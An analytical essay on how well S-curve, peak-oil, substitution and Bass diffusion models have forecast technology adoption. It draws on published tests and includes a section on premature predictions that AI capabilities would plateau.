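The constant $t_0$ is the time when $y$ reaches half of $L$. Growth is fastest then, so $t_0$ is also the inflection point, and the curve after it mirrors the curve before it.

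Dividing the original equation by $y$ shows why the early years are so uninformative:

$$\frac{y'}{y} = k - \frac{k}{L}\,y$$

The percentage growth rate falls in a straight line as adoption $y$ rises, from $k$ at the start to zero at the ceiling $L$. Early data all lie near the start of this line, so they give a good estimate of $k$. Estimating $L$ requires extending the line far beyond the data, so a small error in its slope causes a large error in the ceiling.

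Suppose two technologies each start at 0.1% adoption with $k = 0.5$ a year, so both grow about 65% in the first year. One will level off at 20% of firms and the other at 80%.

| Year | Ceiling of 20% | Ceiling of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.15% | 1.20% |
| 10 | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| 12 | 13.4% | 26.8% |
| 20 | 19.8% | 77.2% |

After five years the gap is 0.05 percentage points. A survey of 1,000 firms would have a margin of error about 14 times as large, and shrinking the margin to the size of the gap would take around 200,000 firms. This assumes the forecaster knows the growth rate, $k$. If they don't, adoption in year 5 can't distinguish the two ceilings, because a technology with an 80% ceiling and a growth rate of about 0.492 reaches the same level that year as one with a 20% ceiling and a growth rate of 0.50. By year 12 the difference is obvious, but by then the technology with the 20% ceiling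 has passed its inflection point.

### What perfect data could not reveal

Better surveys would not fully solve this. If growth is exactly logistic, three error-free measurements are enough to work out $k$, $L$ and $t_0$. But Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, point out that nobody has a reason to assume the brake takes exactly that form. They replace the bracket in the equation with a general braking term $H(y)$, which can be any function that falls from 1 to 0 as $y$ climbs to the ceiling. One such function is

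$$H(y) = \min\left(1,\; 2 - \frac{2y}{L}\right)$$

With this brake, growth is exponential until the technology is halfway to its ceiling, and only then starts to slow. A technology heading for 20% and one heading for 80% would follow identical paths until both reached 10%, so no number of perfect measurements below 10% could distinguish them.

Most real brakes probably don't switch on so abruptly, but something close to it happens whenever the early users differ from everyone else. If enthusiasts adopt a technology among themselves and the rest of the population decides on other grounds, the enthusiasts' record contains no information about the rest. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics in which a tenth of the population differed from the rest in immunity and incubation time. The two sets of case numbers matched for 18 days and then diverged sharply, although the underlying conditions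 had differed from the start.

Fitting software still returns an answer in these situations, but it tends to put the inflection point too early and the ceiling too low. Sandberg and colleagues refitted a logistic curve to a simulated outbreak as each new day's data came in. Until the real inflection point arrived at around day 20, each fit placed it near the date of the forecast. The estimated ceiling similarly tends to come out at about twice the current level, because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point. A peer-reviewed forecast published in July 2020 had Covid-19 peaking that October, with 14.12 million infections in all. A year later the total was at least ten times higher. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound in most cases.

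Forecasters must also choose a type of curve, and the choice matters even after the bend. A logistic curve bends at 50% of its ceiling, while the Gompertz curve, also common, bends at about 37%. If adoption growth peaks when 30% of firms use a technology, the logistic implies a ceiling of 60% and the Gompertz implies 82%. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, counted 29 models that other researchers had recommended and sorted them into three classes by the timing of the bend. They then generated artificial data from known curves to see whether a forecaster could recover the right one. They found it easier to identify a class of plausible models than the best one, and the model that fitted best was not reliably the best forecaster. Averaging the forecasts of several plausible models tended to do better than using any one of them.

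### Hubbert's oil peaks

A forecaster who can't estimate the ceiling from the data might get it from another source. The geologist M. King Hubbert did this for oil in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956). He reasoned that total output since the first well must follow some kind of S-curve, because the ground holds a finite amount. Yearly production is the slope of that curve, so it must rise from zero, peak and return to zero, and the area under the production curve must equal all the oil that will ever come out. He took that area from geologists' estimates of reserves and drew the rest of the production curve by hand.

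For the United States, Hubbert assumed a total of 150 billion barrels, of which companies had already pumped about 52 billion, and got a peak around 1965. He also tried 200 billion, which added the equivalent of eight more East Texas oil fields but moved the peak only to about 1970. American crude production did peak in 1970, then fell for 38 years, and Hubbert became famous. But the forecast that came true was his alternative one. The 1965 date was five years off on a nine-year forecast, which is a miss by the 30% rule that Fye and Mullins used.

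Both forecasts failed in the longer run. Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, reports that annual output fell to a low of 1.8 billion barrels in 2008, passed the 1970 peak in 2018, and in 2019 was over six times what Hubbert's higher curve predicted. By 2021 the country had produced 239 billion barrels, well past his upper estimate of the total it would ever produce. The US Energy Information Administration, in *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026), reports record output of 13.7 million barrels a day in 2025, over 40% above the 1970 rate, and expects slightly more in 2026.

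Hubbert estimated the oil that companies could extract with the methods of 1956, and the recovery after 2008 came from a newer method, large-scale hydraulic fracturing combined with horizontal drilling in shale. His defenders can fairly cite this in support of his geology, but it doesn't excuse his forecast, because he knew that new methods could start a second rise in production. One of his own examples was Illinois, where production had peaked, declined for decades and then climbed to a much higher peak after 1937, when explorers began using the seismograph. His example of a single rise and fall was Ohio, where output passed its 1890s peak in 2019.

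Deming, a geophysicist and a hostile critic, blames much of the error on Hubbert's politics, including his youthful support for handing the economy to engineers, but the choice of a single-peaked curve explains it well enough. Deming also describes a case in which such a curve fit even though the reasoning behind it was wrong. Pennsylvania's anthracite coal output followed a symmetrical curve almost perfectly, but it fell because people stopped wanting the coal, not because the coal ran out.

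Changes in demand also made the world forecast inaccurate. In 1956 Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak in about 2000, and the 30% rule would have allowed an error of 13 years, to 2013. *M. King Hubbert, “Peak Oil,” and U.S. Energy Policy* records a later forecast of a peak around 1995, at 40 billion barrels a year. Actual output in 1995 was about 25 billion barrels and rising, partly because the price shocks of the 1970s had slowed the growth in consumption. Figures in Rigzone's *Who Is the World's Biggest Oil Producer?* imply output of about 101 million barrels a day in 2025, or 37 billion a year, for oil of all kinds. Sandberg and colleagues collected later predictions of peak oil and found that forecasters had repeatedly predicted an imminent peak, and that every prediction whose date had passed was wrong.

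### Forecasting the world's fuels

A share of a market can't exceed 100%, so forecasting shares avoids having to estimate how much of something the world contains. In 1971 J. C. Fisher and R. H. Pry, two researchers at General Electric, proposed a model of one technology replacing another. They set the ceiling at 100% and applied the logistic equation to the new technology's share, $f$:

$$\ln\frac{f}{1-f} = k(t-t_0)$$

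The left side rises in a straight line over time, so a forecaster can simply extend the line. If a new material takes six years to go from 5% to 20% of a market, the model predicts that it will reach 50% a little over five years later and 80% after another five years or so. Their cases included synthetic fibres replacing natural ones and margarine replacing butter. The model assumes that a substitution which has started will finish, though they warned that some buyers might never switch. Americans have since gone back to eating more butter than margarine.

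Cesare Marchetti, a physicist at a research institute near Vienna, extended the model in the 1970s to several competitors at once, using software by his colleague Nebojsa Nakicenovic. In their model of world energy, wood gave way to coal, coal to oil, and oil to natural gas and nuclear power. A new fuel's share rises along one straight line and later falls along another. Between the two, its share is whatever the other fuels leave. The lines matched more than a century of data so well that Marchetti wrote of the system as if it had "a schedule, a will, and a clock."

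*Energy scenarios* (Devezas, LePoire and colleagues, 2008) compared his forecast for 2000 with what happened. The table adds approximate shares of commercial energy in the mid-1970s, when his data ended, as a no-change baseline.

| Fuel | Share in the mid-1970s | Marchetti's forecast for 2000 | Actual share around 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 46% | 25% | 37% |
| Natural gas | 19% | 52% | 25% |
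| Coal | 28% | 10% | 25% |

The forecast was off by an average of 18 percentage points per fuel, while assuming no change would have been off by about 6. Vaclav Smil, an energy historian whom Devezas and colleagues quote, argued that after 1973 fuels stopped replacing one another and their shares became nearly stable. He attributed this partly to a worldwide revival of coal, the stalling of nuclear power and the collapse of the Soviet Union. He rejected Marchetti's belief that such events could only disturb the trend briefly, and the figures support him.

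The model's users were slow to accept this. One researcher pointed out the flattening in 1989, but supporters expected the deviations to disappear, and the Vienna institute was still publishing the unchanged model in 2002. Theodore Modis, a physicist and business forecaster who had published updates of Marchetti's chart, reviewed the model's record in *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century* (2024) and concluded that the model is no longer valid.

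Later attempts to restore the smooth curves show why a close fit proves little. Devezas and colleagues restored them by treating oil and gas as one fuel and counting improvements in energy efficiency as another. Modis did it by combining oil with coal, leaving gas separate, and starting the data in 1965. Both groupings have a sensible justification, since oil and gas are extracted in similar ways, and oil and coal are the heaviest polluters. But the researchers chose their groups after seeing which lines had bent, and the two choices contradict each other.

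Modis's forecasts use data up to 2020, so a few can already be checked against later data. His curve for the world's total energy use, which he thought had passed its midpoint in 2005, gave 620 exajoules for 2025, with a 90% range up to about 631. By the accounting method he used, the world had already reached 620 by 2023, and two more years of growth would put 2025 near 640. His forecast would then be only about 3% too low, but the actual figure would be outside his range. The 2025 figure can't be checked directly because the main source of the data has since changed how it counts nuclear and renewable power.

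His forecast for renewables was much better. In 2020 wind generated nearly twice as much electricity as solar, and he predicted that solar would overtake it after 2024. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) shows that solar first overtook wind in 2025, when solar generated 8.7% of the world's electricity and wind generated 8.4%.

### How S-curves do against a simple baseline

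Single forecasts like these can be right or wrong by luck, so a larger test is more informative. *Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) used the number of papers posted each month in 148 subject categories of arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers. It fitted an S-curve to the first third of each series, and separately to the first two thirds, and forecast the following three years each time. The baseline was ARIMA, a standard statistical method, in a simple form that predicts each month from the previous month's value and forecast error.

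Across all the forecasts, the S-curves had a mean percentage error of 985%, against 50% for the baseline. Their median error was 36%, against 38% for the baseline, so a few very bad forecasts account for the high mean. Most of these came from fields that had barely grown. A flat series contains no bend, so the fitting program put the start of explosive growth in the last few months of data, which improved the fit slightly but made the forecast far too high. Sandberg and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which the curve flattens too soon, but both occur because the data don't contain the information needed to fit the curve.

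Glavackij and colleagues conclude that practitioners should prefer the simple baseline. Their figures are a little kinder to S-curves than that. On a smaller set of categories held back for testing, where they reported young and mature fields separately, the results were:

| Data used for the fit | S-curve, mean error | S-curve, median error | Baseline, mean error | Baseline, median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
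| First third of the series | 5,876% | 43% | 60% | 52% |
| First two thirds | 35% | 23% | 50% | 27% |

With two thirds of the record available, the S-curve beat the baseline on both measures. Even on young fields its median error was lower, and a person looking at the charts would probably have thrown out the worst forecasts. But the held-back set was only a small fraction of the 148 categories, so one or two series could have changed these figures a lot. Paper counts are also an odd choice for fitting an S-curve, since a scientific field has no obvious ceiling.

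### When the method works

The mature fields in that test show one condition under which S-curves can be trusted, which is that growth has clearly started to slow. By then the data contain information about $L$ that was missing before. Sandberg and colleagues cite an analysis of a growth model in which early measurements were sensitive to $k$ and hardly at all to $L$, and this reversed after the inflection point. The forecaster still has to know roughly how symmetrical the curve is, for the reason the Gompertz example showed, and there is less growth left to forecast.

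Knowing the ceiling from outside the data also helps, but only if the ceiling is fixed. For example, no more than 100% of households can own a telephone. Hubbert's ceiling also came from outside the data, but it was an estimate that depended on prices and drilling methods, and both changed. Even a fixed limit of 100% doesn't predict how far a technology will spread, since the 80% and 20% technologies above could both have spread through the same population of firms.

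Knowing a logistic curve's growth rate is only a limited help in predicting its ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues sampled five noisy points from the early part of a logistic curve with a true ceiling of 1, and repeated this 500 times. When they estimated all the parameters from the data, the average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88. When they supplied the true growth rate, it was 1.04. But the individual estimates were slightly more scattered with the growth rate supplied, and the test assumed from the start that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the true value.

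Forecasts also look promising for substitutions that are well under way. Solar's overtaking of wind is an example, though its predictably falling costs also made it easier to forecast. Marchetti's forecast that gas would take more than half the market is weaker counterevidence than it seems, because gas had under a fifth when he made it. The rule is still unreliable, since Fisher and Pry would have considered a fifth more than enough for a forecast.

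Simple S-curve methods compare well with more complex ones. *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations*, a 2001 chapter by Meade and Islam, concludes that no single model is best for everything, and that models with a fixed ceiling estimated from the data are hard to outperform. Bass forecasts have the same trouble with early data, because their ceiling is the size of the market.

### Steady trends and the forecast that AI would level off

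An S-curve that is correct for one method can mislead a forecaster who applies it to the whole technology. *Logistic Substitution Model and Technological Forecasting* (Kucharavy and De Guio, 2009) describes models in which growth is the sum of several logistic curves. For example, a single curve fits American nuclear tests poorly, but two curves, centred on 1963 and 1983, fit them well.

A long enough series of such curves can add up to steady exponential growth. Suppose that engineers find a new technique every two years, and that each one eventually doubles a machine's performance twice. Each technique follows a logistic curve with $k = 1$ and takes about 4.4 years to go from 10% to 90% of its full effect. Overall performance then doubles once a year, and its growth stays within about 0.2% of that pace. An engineer working on any one technique would correctly report diminishing returns,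 even while overall performance kept growing exponentially. The total flattens only when new techniques stop arriving. Computer chips have a similar history. Processor clock speeds stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing.

This helps explain the forecasts since 2024 that AI was about to level off. In March 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus predicted that the year would bring no massive advance, several companies with models at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4, and either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. Much of this came true. Rivals caught up, and GPT-5 didn't appear until August 2025. In November 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over its predecessor. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training,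 the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, had plateaued. Marcus took the reports as confirmation that language models had reached diminishing returns.

The reports about pre-training were broadly right, but many people wrongly concluded from them that the models themselves would stop improving. That September, OpenAI had already released o1, a model trained by trial and error to reason at length before answering, and most of the next year's gains came from this newer technique.

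METR, a group that tests AI models, estimates the length of software tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. For the best models, this length rose from about half an hour in October 2024 to about five hours in November 2025, faster than METR's earlier trend of doubling every seven months.

A second round of doubts followed GPT-5, which many users found underwhelming. In August 2025 the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in The New Yorker what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours on METR's measure, and the best result more than doubled within about three months. Capabilities kept rising through 2026, with no plateau by December. Few of these warnings came from fitted curves, but they went wrong in the same way as the fits Sandberg and colleagues describe, by placing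 the bend in the curve at the present.

METR's measure covers software tasks and allows a 50% failure rate, so it can't show that every ability is growing at this pace. Like all early data, it also can't show how far away the ceiling is, because a logistic curve far below its ceiling looks like a steady exponential. If growth slows abruptly enough, the curve looks exponential right up to the halfway mark. The trend is good evidence against the claim that the curve had already begun to bend, but anyone who extends it for another ten years is also assuming that the ceiling $L$ is high enough to allow it.

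## How accurate are forecasts from the Bass model?

The Bass model offers an explanation for the S-curve's shape and predicts when sales will peak. Companies want that date so they know when to stop building factories. The model owes its reputation largely to one such date, which Bass predicted correctly in the 1960s. It has done worse in later tests, mainly because forecasters have to estimate the curve from the few years of sales data available when they need the forecast.

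### The equation and the date of the peak

Suppose $m$ people will eventually buy a product and $Y$ of them have bought it so far. The model gives the rate of new purchases as

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = p(m-Y) + q\,\frac{Y}{m}(m-Y)$$

Both terms contain $m - Y$, the people who haven't bought yet. Each year a fraction $p$ of them buy regardless of what others have done. Another fraction, equal to $q$ times the share of the market that already owns the product, buy because others have. If $p$ is zero, the equation becomes the logistic equation, in which adoption can't start from zero owners because there is nobody to imitate.

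Forecasters often use $p = 0.03$ and $q = 0.38$ as typical values. These are averages from *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990), which pooled 213 applications from 15 articles. With these values, sales in a market of one million people would start at a rate of 30,000 a year, all to independent buyers. Once 200,000 people own the product, sales would be 24,000 a year to independent buyers and about 61,000 a year to imitators.

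To find the peak, write $F = Y/m$ for the share of the market that has bought. Sales are then $m(p+qF)(1-F)$, and they are highest where the derivative with respect to $F$ is zero:

$$q(1-F) - (p+qF) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad F^* = \frac{q-p}{2q}$$

The date follows from integrating the original equation, starting from no buyers at time zero:

$$\ln\frac{p+qF}{p(1-F)} = (p+q)\,t$$

At the peak, $p+qF^* = (p+q)/2$ and $1-F^* = (p+q)/2q$. The fraction inside the logarithm therefore reduces to $q/p$, and the peak comes at

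$$t^* = \frac{\ln(q/p)}{p+q}$$

With the typical values, sales peak $\ln(12.7)/0.41$, or about 6.2, years after launch. By then 46% of the eventual buyers have bought, and sales are running at 11% of the market a year. If $p$ is larger than $q$, sales are highest at launch and then fall. *The Bass Model*, by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, illustrates this pattern with blockbuster films.

The formula for the date doesn't include the size of the market, $m$, but an error in $m$ can still make the date wrong, because forecasters usually estimate $m$, $p$ and $q$ from the same sales figures. Bass regressed each year's sales on the number of earlier buyers and its square. Most researchers now use nonlinear least squares to fit the curve that solves the model's equation directly to the sales data. With either method, an error in $m$ shifts the estimates of $p$ and $q$.

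### The colour television forecast

*A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (Bass, 1969) fitted the model to historical sales of eleven household products and reported good predictions of the size and timing of their sales peaks. It also forecast future sales of colour televisions in the United States. In *Comments on “A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables”* (2004), Bass recalled making this forecast in 1966 from three years of sales. The model predicted a peak of 6.7 million sets in 1968. Sales did peak that year, slightly below that figure. The industry had been more optimistic and built capacity for 14 million picture tubes, and the downturn after 1968 hurt it badly.

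Bass's forecast was better than those of people with a great deal at stake, and a manufacturer who believed him would have saved a lot of money. But it was one forecast for one product, and it looked only two years ahead. It was also fragile, because three years of sales are just enough to determine the model's three unknown numbers. The curve passes exactly through the data whatever the data are, so the forecaster can't tell from the fit that something is wrong. Lilien and his co-authors ask for at least four observations.

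The 1968 peak did not last, as total American sales of colour sets climbed well past that level in the early 1970s. The later rise included replacements and second sets, so it doesn't strictly contradict a model of first purchases, but a factory owner would have cared about total sales.

### Why the estimates drift

The most important study of the model's reliability is Van den Bulte and Lilien's *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (1997), which re-estimated the model for twelve innovations as each later observation came in. When the number of adopters rose by 10%, the estimated market size $m$ rose by about 5%, while the estimates of $q$ fell by about 10% and those of $p$ rose by about 15%. In many published studies, the estimated market size was also suspiciously close to the number of people who had already bought.

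One possible explanation for the drift in the estimates is that the Bass model is wrong about how people buy. To check, researchers simulated sales from the model, added noise, and fitted the model to the result. The estimates drifted by about the same amount, even though the model had generated the underlying sales. In conditions like those marketers face, the fitted $m$ and $p$ could each be 20% too low and $q$ 30% too high. The errors were smaller when the data series was longer, had less noise, and ended closer to the market ceiling.

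It's useful to put all three errors into the earlier example and see what they do to a forecast.

| | True curve | Curve with the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Eventual buyers | 1,000,000 | 800,000 |
| Time of peak | 6.2 years | 5.8 years |
| Yearly sales rate at the peak | 110,600 | 108,600 |
| Yearly sales rate after ten years | 63,400 | 40,400 |

The errors largely cancel at the peak, where the date is off by less than five months and the height by 2%, but not afterwards. By year ten the forecast is 36% too low, and it leaves out a fifth of the market. A Bass forecast can therefore be nearly right about the peak but badly wrong about how far the product will spread. Van den Bulte and Lilien concluded that the errors were large enough to make long-term prediction with models of this type "problematic."

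Researchers still publish estimates that fit this pattern. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) fitted the model to home solar installations. The estimated ceiling was 118,600, 6% above the 112,086 systems already installed by the end of May 2024. The estimate of $p$ was indistinguishable from zero, so the Bass curve was effectively logistic. The estimated inflection point was January 2023, so the data include some slowing, and the ceiling may be about right. But a temporary surge in demand followed by a lull would produce the same curve.

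### Testing the date of the peak

The table shows typical biases, and noise in a particular product's sales can push its estimates much further off. Krishnan, Feng and Jain (2023), in *Peak sales time prediction in new product sales*, tested how well the model predicts when sales will peak for 18 products, from 1980s cordless phones to smartphones. For each product, they fitted the model to the first five years of sales, then the first six, and so on until the peak year. They dropped 16 data sets in which the fit failed or sales had a long flat start, leaving 130.

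Their iPhone results show how the forecasts behave. Sales peaked in year 9.

| Data up to | Years of data | Forecast peak, years after launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 2012 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2013 | 7 | 6.1 |
| 2014 | 8 | 6.6 |
| 2015 | 9 | 7.4 |
| 2018 | 12 | 9.0 |

All of these forecasts put the peak in the past. A manager who trusted the model in 2011 would have concluded that iPhone sales were already at their peak, but Apple sold about 72 million that year and 231 million in 2015. Krishnan and his co-authors describe the forecasts as quite close to the true date, but only the one made three years after the peak was correct. The others may have been wrong partly because most iPhones sold in later years replaced older ones, and the model doesn't cover replacement sales.

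The forecasts for the digital camera were much more accurate. Three data sets put the peak at 10.7, 10.2 and 11 years, against an actual 10. The paper advises against using the two shortest data sets, in which the estimate of $p$ was not statistically significant.

Krishnan and colleagues report a regression that explains the size of the error, but not an average error for the 130 data sets. The regression's coefficients imply that doubling the years of data cuts the typical error by a bit more than half. That partly reflects the design of the test, because the longest data set for each product runs up to the peak year, when there is hardly anything left to forecast. They justify including it by arguing that managers don't recognise a peak until well after it.

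The other main influence is noise. Their measure of it compares how much sales grow between launch and peak, according to the fitted curve, with how much the actual figures scatter around the curve:

$$\text{VON} = \frac{\ln(S_{\text{peak}}/S_{\text{launch}})}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}$$

Here $S$ is the yearly sales rate on the fitted curve and $\sigma$ is the scatter. They say VON must be above 28.7 for a forecast to be within about 8% of the true date, and above 14.3 for it to be within 12%. Below the threshold, a manager should expect an error of around 50%. With typical values of $p$ and $q$, peak sales are only 3.7 times launch sales, so reaching 28.7 requires yearly sales to stay within about 3% of a smooth curve. The scatter can be larger for products that start very slowly and then grow enormously.

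A 50% error is larger than a very crude guess would have produced. The 18 products took between 7 and 20 years to peak, with a median of 12, which stays the same if any one product is left out. Someone who guessed "year 12" every time would have missed by 19% on average. This baseline uses data from products that hadn't all peaked when the forecasts were needed, so it makes guessing look somewhat better than it would have been. Still, the comparison means that the Bass forecast adds information about the date only when sales have been smooth, so the model's users need to check that first. All 18 products also succeeded and had a clear peak, so the test doesn't show what the model would predict for a product that failed.

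### Testing sales a year or two ahead

Over short horizons, the plain Bass model does reasonably well against more elaborate versions. In *On the Bass diffusion theory, empirical models and out-of-sample forecasting*, Franses (2003) used the same twelve series as Van den Bulte and Lilien, which cover air conditioners, colour television, hybrid corn, an antibiotic, medical scanners and several teaching reforms. He held back the last two observations of each series and forecast them with four versions of the model, two of which added a term that lets an unusually good or bad year affect the next.

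The carry-over terms improved forecasts one year ahead, where the best version cut the squared error by a median of 27% compared with Bass's original regression. But two years ahead, the original regression had the best average rank. In several series, the squared error differed between versions by a factor of 30 to 50, so the errors themselves differed by a factor of five to seven. For colour television, the product that made the model famous, adding last year's sales to the regression cut the squared error by about four fifths one year ahead and by more than half two years ahead.

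Franses's test was easy because each model was fitted to nearly all of the product's history. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) used data from much earlier in the curve and compared five models on quarters held back from the estimation. The Bass model did worst, with a mean error of 47%, compared with 16% for the best, which modeled each household's choice between buying now and waiting. The estimated $p$ and $q$ imply a peak about 24 years after the start, so the Bass model was fitted to little more than the beginning of the curve, and the researchers attribute its poor performance to this. Household models also need far more detailed data than most forecasters have.

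### Do the repairs help?

Since 1969, researchers have proposed dozens of changes to the model, some of which add terms to the equation. The best known of these is the generalised Bass model, which multiplies the whole right-hand side by a factor that rises when the price falls or advertising increases. According to Krishnan and colleagues' review of earlier tests, it forecast three data sets better than the plain model one period ahead. Someone forecasting five years ahead would first need forecasts of the price and the advertising budget. Bass and the generalised model's other inventors explained that the plain model does well without prices because, if the price falls at a steady rate, the estimates of $p$ and $q$ already absorb the effect. The extra term therefore helps most when prices move irregularly, which is when they are hardest to forecast.

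Another approach makes the curve more flexible. Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, used a model in which people differ in their readiness to buy, so the curve can be skewed in either direction. On real data, it was more accurate than the Bass model one step ahead, but its accuracy fell faster at two and three steps. It was more accurate at all three horizons on simulated data, but they had generated those data from the flexible model. Van den Bulte and Lilien likewise found that adding free parameters made the estimates drift more. A flexible model has more parameters to estimate from the same few observations, and its errors grow with the horizon.

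This is why simpler models tend to forecast better. Krishnan and colleagues cite a comparison of telephone forecasts over 10 to 11 years, in which models with two or three parameters beat those with four. In a study of packaged consumer goods, complex models fitted the early weeks better than simple ones but forecast the later weeks worse. There are exceptions, such as the spread of compact discs in twelve countries, which a flexible version of the logistic curve forecast best. Averaging several plausible models is a sensible protection against picking the wrong one, and Meade and Islam found it useful for S-curves in general, but it can't supply the ceiling if none of the models can estimate it.

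Other fixes address the actual problem by bringing in information from outside the sales record. Lilien and colleagues recommend setting $m$ separately, for example from a survey of what people intend to buy, and estimating only $p$ and $q$ from sales. If the survey is wrong, the estimates of $p$ and $q$ will be wrong too. They also point out that good estimates require several years of sales data, and by then the company has made its main investments.

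Bayesian methods are a more gradual version of the same idea. The forecaster starts with a range of plausible values for $p$, $q$ and $m$, called a prior, and narrows or shifts it as sales data come in. Maier and Scherer (2026), in *Predicting future insurance markets*, applied this to privately owned electric cars in Germany, taking the prior from older products and expert judgement. They drew many sets of values and added random shocks to each resulting curve to produce a spread of possible futures. That spread is useful in itself, because Boswijk and Franses (2002), in *The Econometrics Of The Bass Diffusion Model*, found that the standard methods often seriously overestimate how precise their estimates are. In the early years, whether the central forecast improves depends almost entirely on the prior, and therefore on how well the forecaster chose the older products.

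Meade and Islam (2006), in *Modelling and forecasting the diffusion of innovation*, reviewed 25 years of this work, and researchers are still adding versions. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, survey models with random shocks, rival brands and successive generations of a product. More versions give forecasters more ways to fit past data, but the comparisons so far give little reason to expect better forecasts several years ahead.

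### Bass forecasts of AI use

Nobody appears to have published a Bass forecast of how many people or firms will use generative AI and then checked it against actual use. *Toward a new AI winter* (2026) found only a few quantitative models of the spread of AI, and the Bass model application it describes was to American patents. Patents belong to the invention stage, so an accurate forecast of them would be weak evidence about adoption.

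The closest thing to a test on AI use comes from one large company. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) fitted several curves to 18 months of weekly users of an AI document tool among 1,200 employees. The Bass curve's typical error was more than four times that of the researchers' own model. The comparison measured fit to past data rather than forecasts, and the researchers had designed their model for the purpose. Still, weekly use dipped before recovering, which a Bass curve for the number of adopters cannot reproduce because it assumes that adopters never stop using the product.

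OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so a forecaster working now would have only about four years of yearly figures, the bare minimum for estimating the Bass model's three parameters. Quarterly figures would give four times as many points but wouldn't help much. When Krishnan and colleagues tried them for the iPhone, the forecasts were nearly the same as those from yearly figures, and the data were noisier.

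## Can a new product be forecast from similar older ones?

A company often has to decide how big a factory to build before it has sold anything, so it can't wait for the four or more years of sales data that a Bass model needs. Instead, forecasters usually find older products that seem similar, fit the Bass model to their sales, and assume the new product will have the same strength of independent buying (p) and imitation (q). Marketing researchers call this "guessing by analogy."

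Forecasters have to get the size of the market (m) from another source, because two products can spread at the same pace through markets of very different sizes. They use surveys of what people intend to buy, population figures or managers' judgement. Once p and q are fixed, a survey that overstates m by 30% makes every year's sales forecast 30% too high. Surveys are least reliable for very new products, because people can't picture how they would use them. Albers (2004), in *Forecasting the Diffusion of an Innovation Prior to Launch*, gives the example of T-Mobile, which thought that only busy business travellers would need a mobile phone and did not foresee millions of teenagers using phones for entertainment.

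### The DirecTV forecast

The best-known success of forecasting by analogy is a 1992 forecast of American satellite television subscriptions, made two years before the DirecTV service launched. In *DIRECTV*, Bass, Gordon and colleagues (2001) explain that they based the forecast partly on consumers' stated intentions and partly on an analogy. They asked managers whether subscriptions would grow more like colour television sales in the 1960s or cable subscriptions in the 1980s, and the managers chose cable. Bass and his co-authors judged the forecast "quite good" against actual subscriptions from 1994 to 1999.

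In 1993, an executive at the leading maker of decoders for older, larger satellite dishes doubted that the new satellite television service would have much impact (*Beating Swords Into Sitcoms?*, Los Angeles Times). By January 2000, the new satellite services had about 12 million American subscribers, and DirecTV held 70% of the market (Schaeffler, 2000, *U.S. DBS Subscriber Growth*).

But the forecast covers one product and five yearly observations, which aren't independent because most of one year's subscribers are still there the next year. It also doesn't show that the managers chose the right analogue, since a forecast based on colour television might have done as well, and part of the forecast came from the survey of intentions.

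Other early studies had even less evidence. *High-Definition Television* (Bayus, 1993) used the histories of earlier products to judge three published sales forecasts that differed widely. High-definition sets were not yet on sale, so Bayus could not check his conclusions against actual sales. Robert Thomas tested his procedure for choosing analogues on two data points.

### A test on 21 products

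Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics*, ran a much larger test. They took 23 consumer electronics products sold in the United States and launched before 1995, such as the fax machine and the camcorder, and estimated p and q for each using only sales up to 1995. They used these values to forecast sales of 21 products launched later, including smartphones, DVD players and digital cameras, which had 210 yearly sales figures in total.

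To measure similarity, the researchers compared products on 13 features, including whether a product was portable, whether buyers would replace it within five years, how many days a person on an average income would have to work to afford it, and when it was launched. They scored the forecasts by mean absolute percentage error, but divided each miss by the product's average yearly sales instead of that year's sales, so that tiny early sales wouldn't inflate the error. The table gives the average error for each way of choosing p and q. The last column leaves out personal video recorders, which most methods forecast extremely badly.

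| Where p and q came from | Mean error | Without personal video recorders |
|---|---|---|
| Published average of 13 products | 103% | 90% |
| Published average of 9 products | 69% | 70% |
| One older product chosen at random | 69% | 66% |
| The most similar older product | 65% | 61% |
| The three most similar | 59% | 50% |
| The five most similar | 53% | 47% |
| All 23 older products | 53% | 51% |
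| A regression on product features | 54% | 51% |
| The best single analogue, chosen in hindsight | 30% | 30% |
| The Bass model fitted to the actual sales | 14% | 14% |

Forecasts based on the most similar older product were hardly better than those based on a random one, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.33). The most similar product gave the lower error for 15 of the 21 products, though mostly by less than ten percentage points. For DVD players it was much worse, with an error of 113% against 51% for a random choice.

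Forecasts from the five most similar products also beat forecasts from the full set of 23 on 15 products, again mostly by small margins. One statistical test favoured using similar products over using all of them, but the researchers advise caution because they were comparing many methods at once. Some of the advantage may have come from recency, since launch date was one of the 13 features. The data are therefore consistent with a small benefit from similarity, but not with the large one that people assume when they argue over which single analogue is right.

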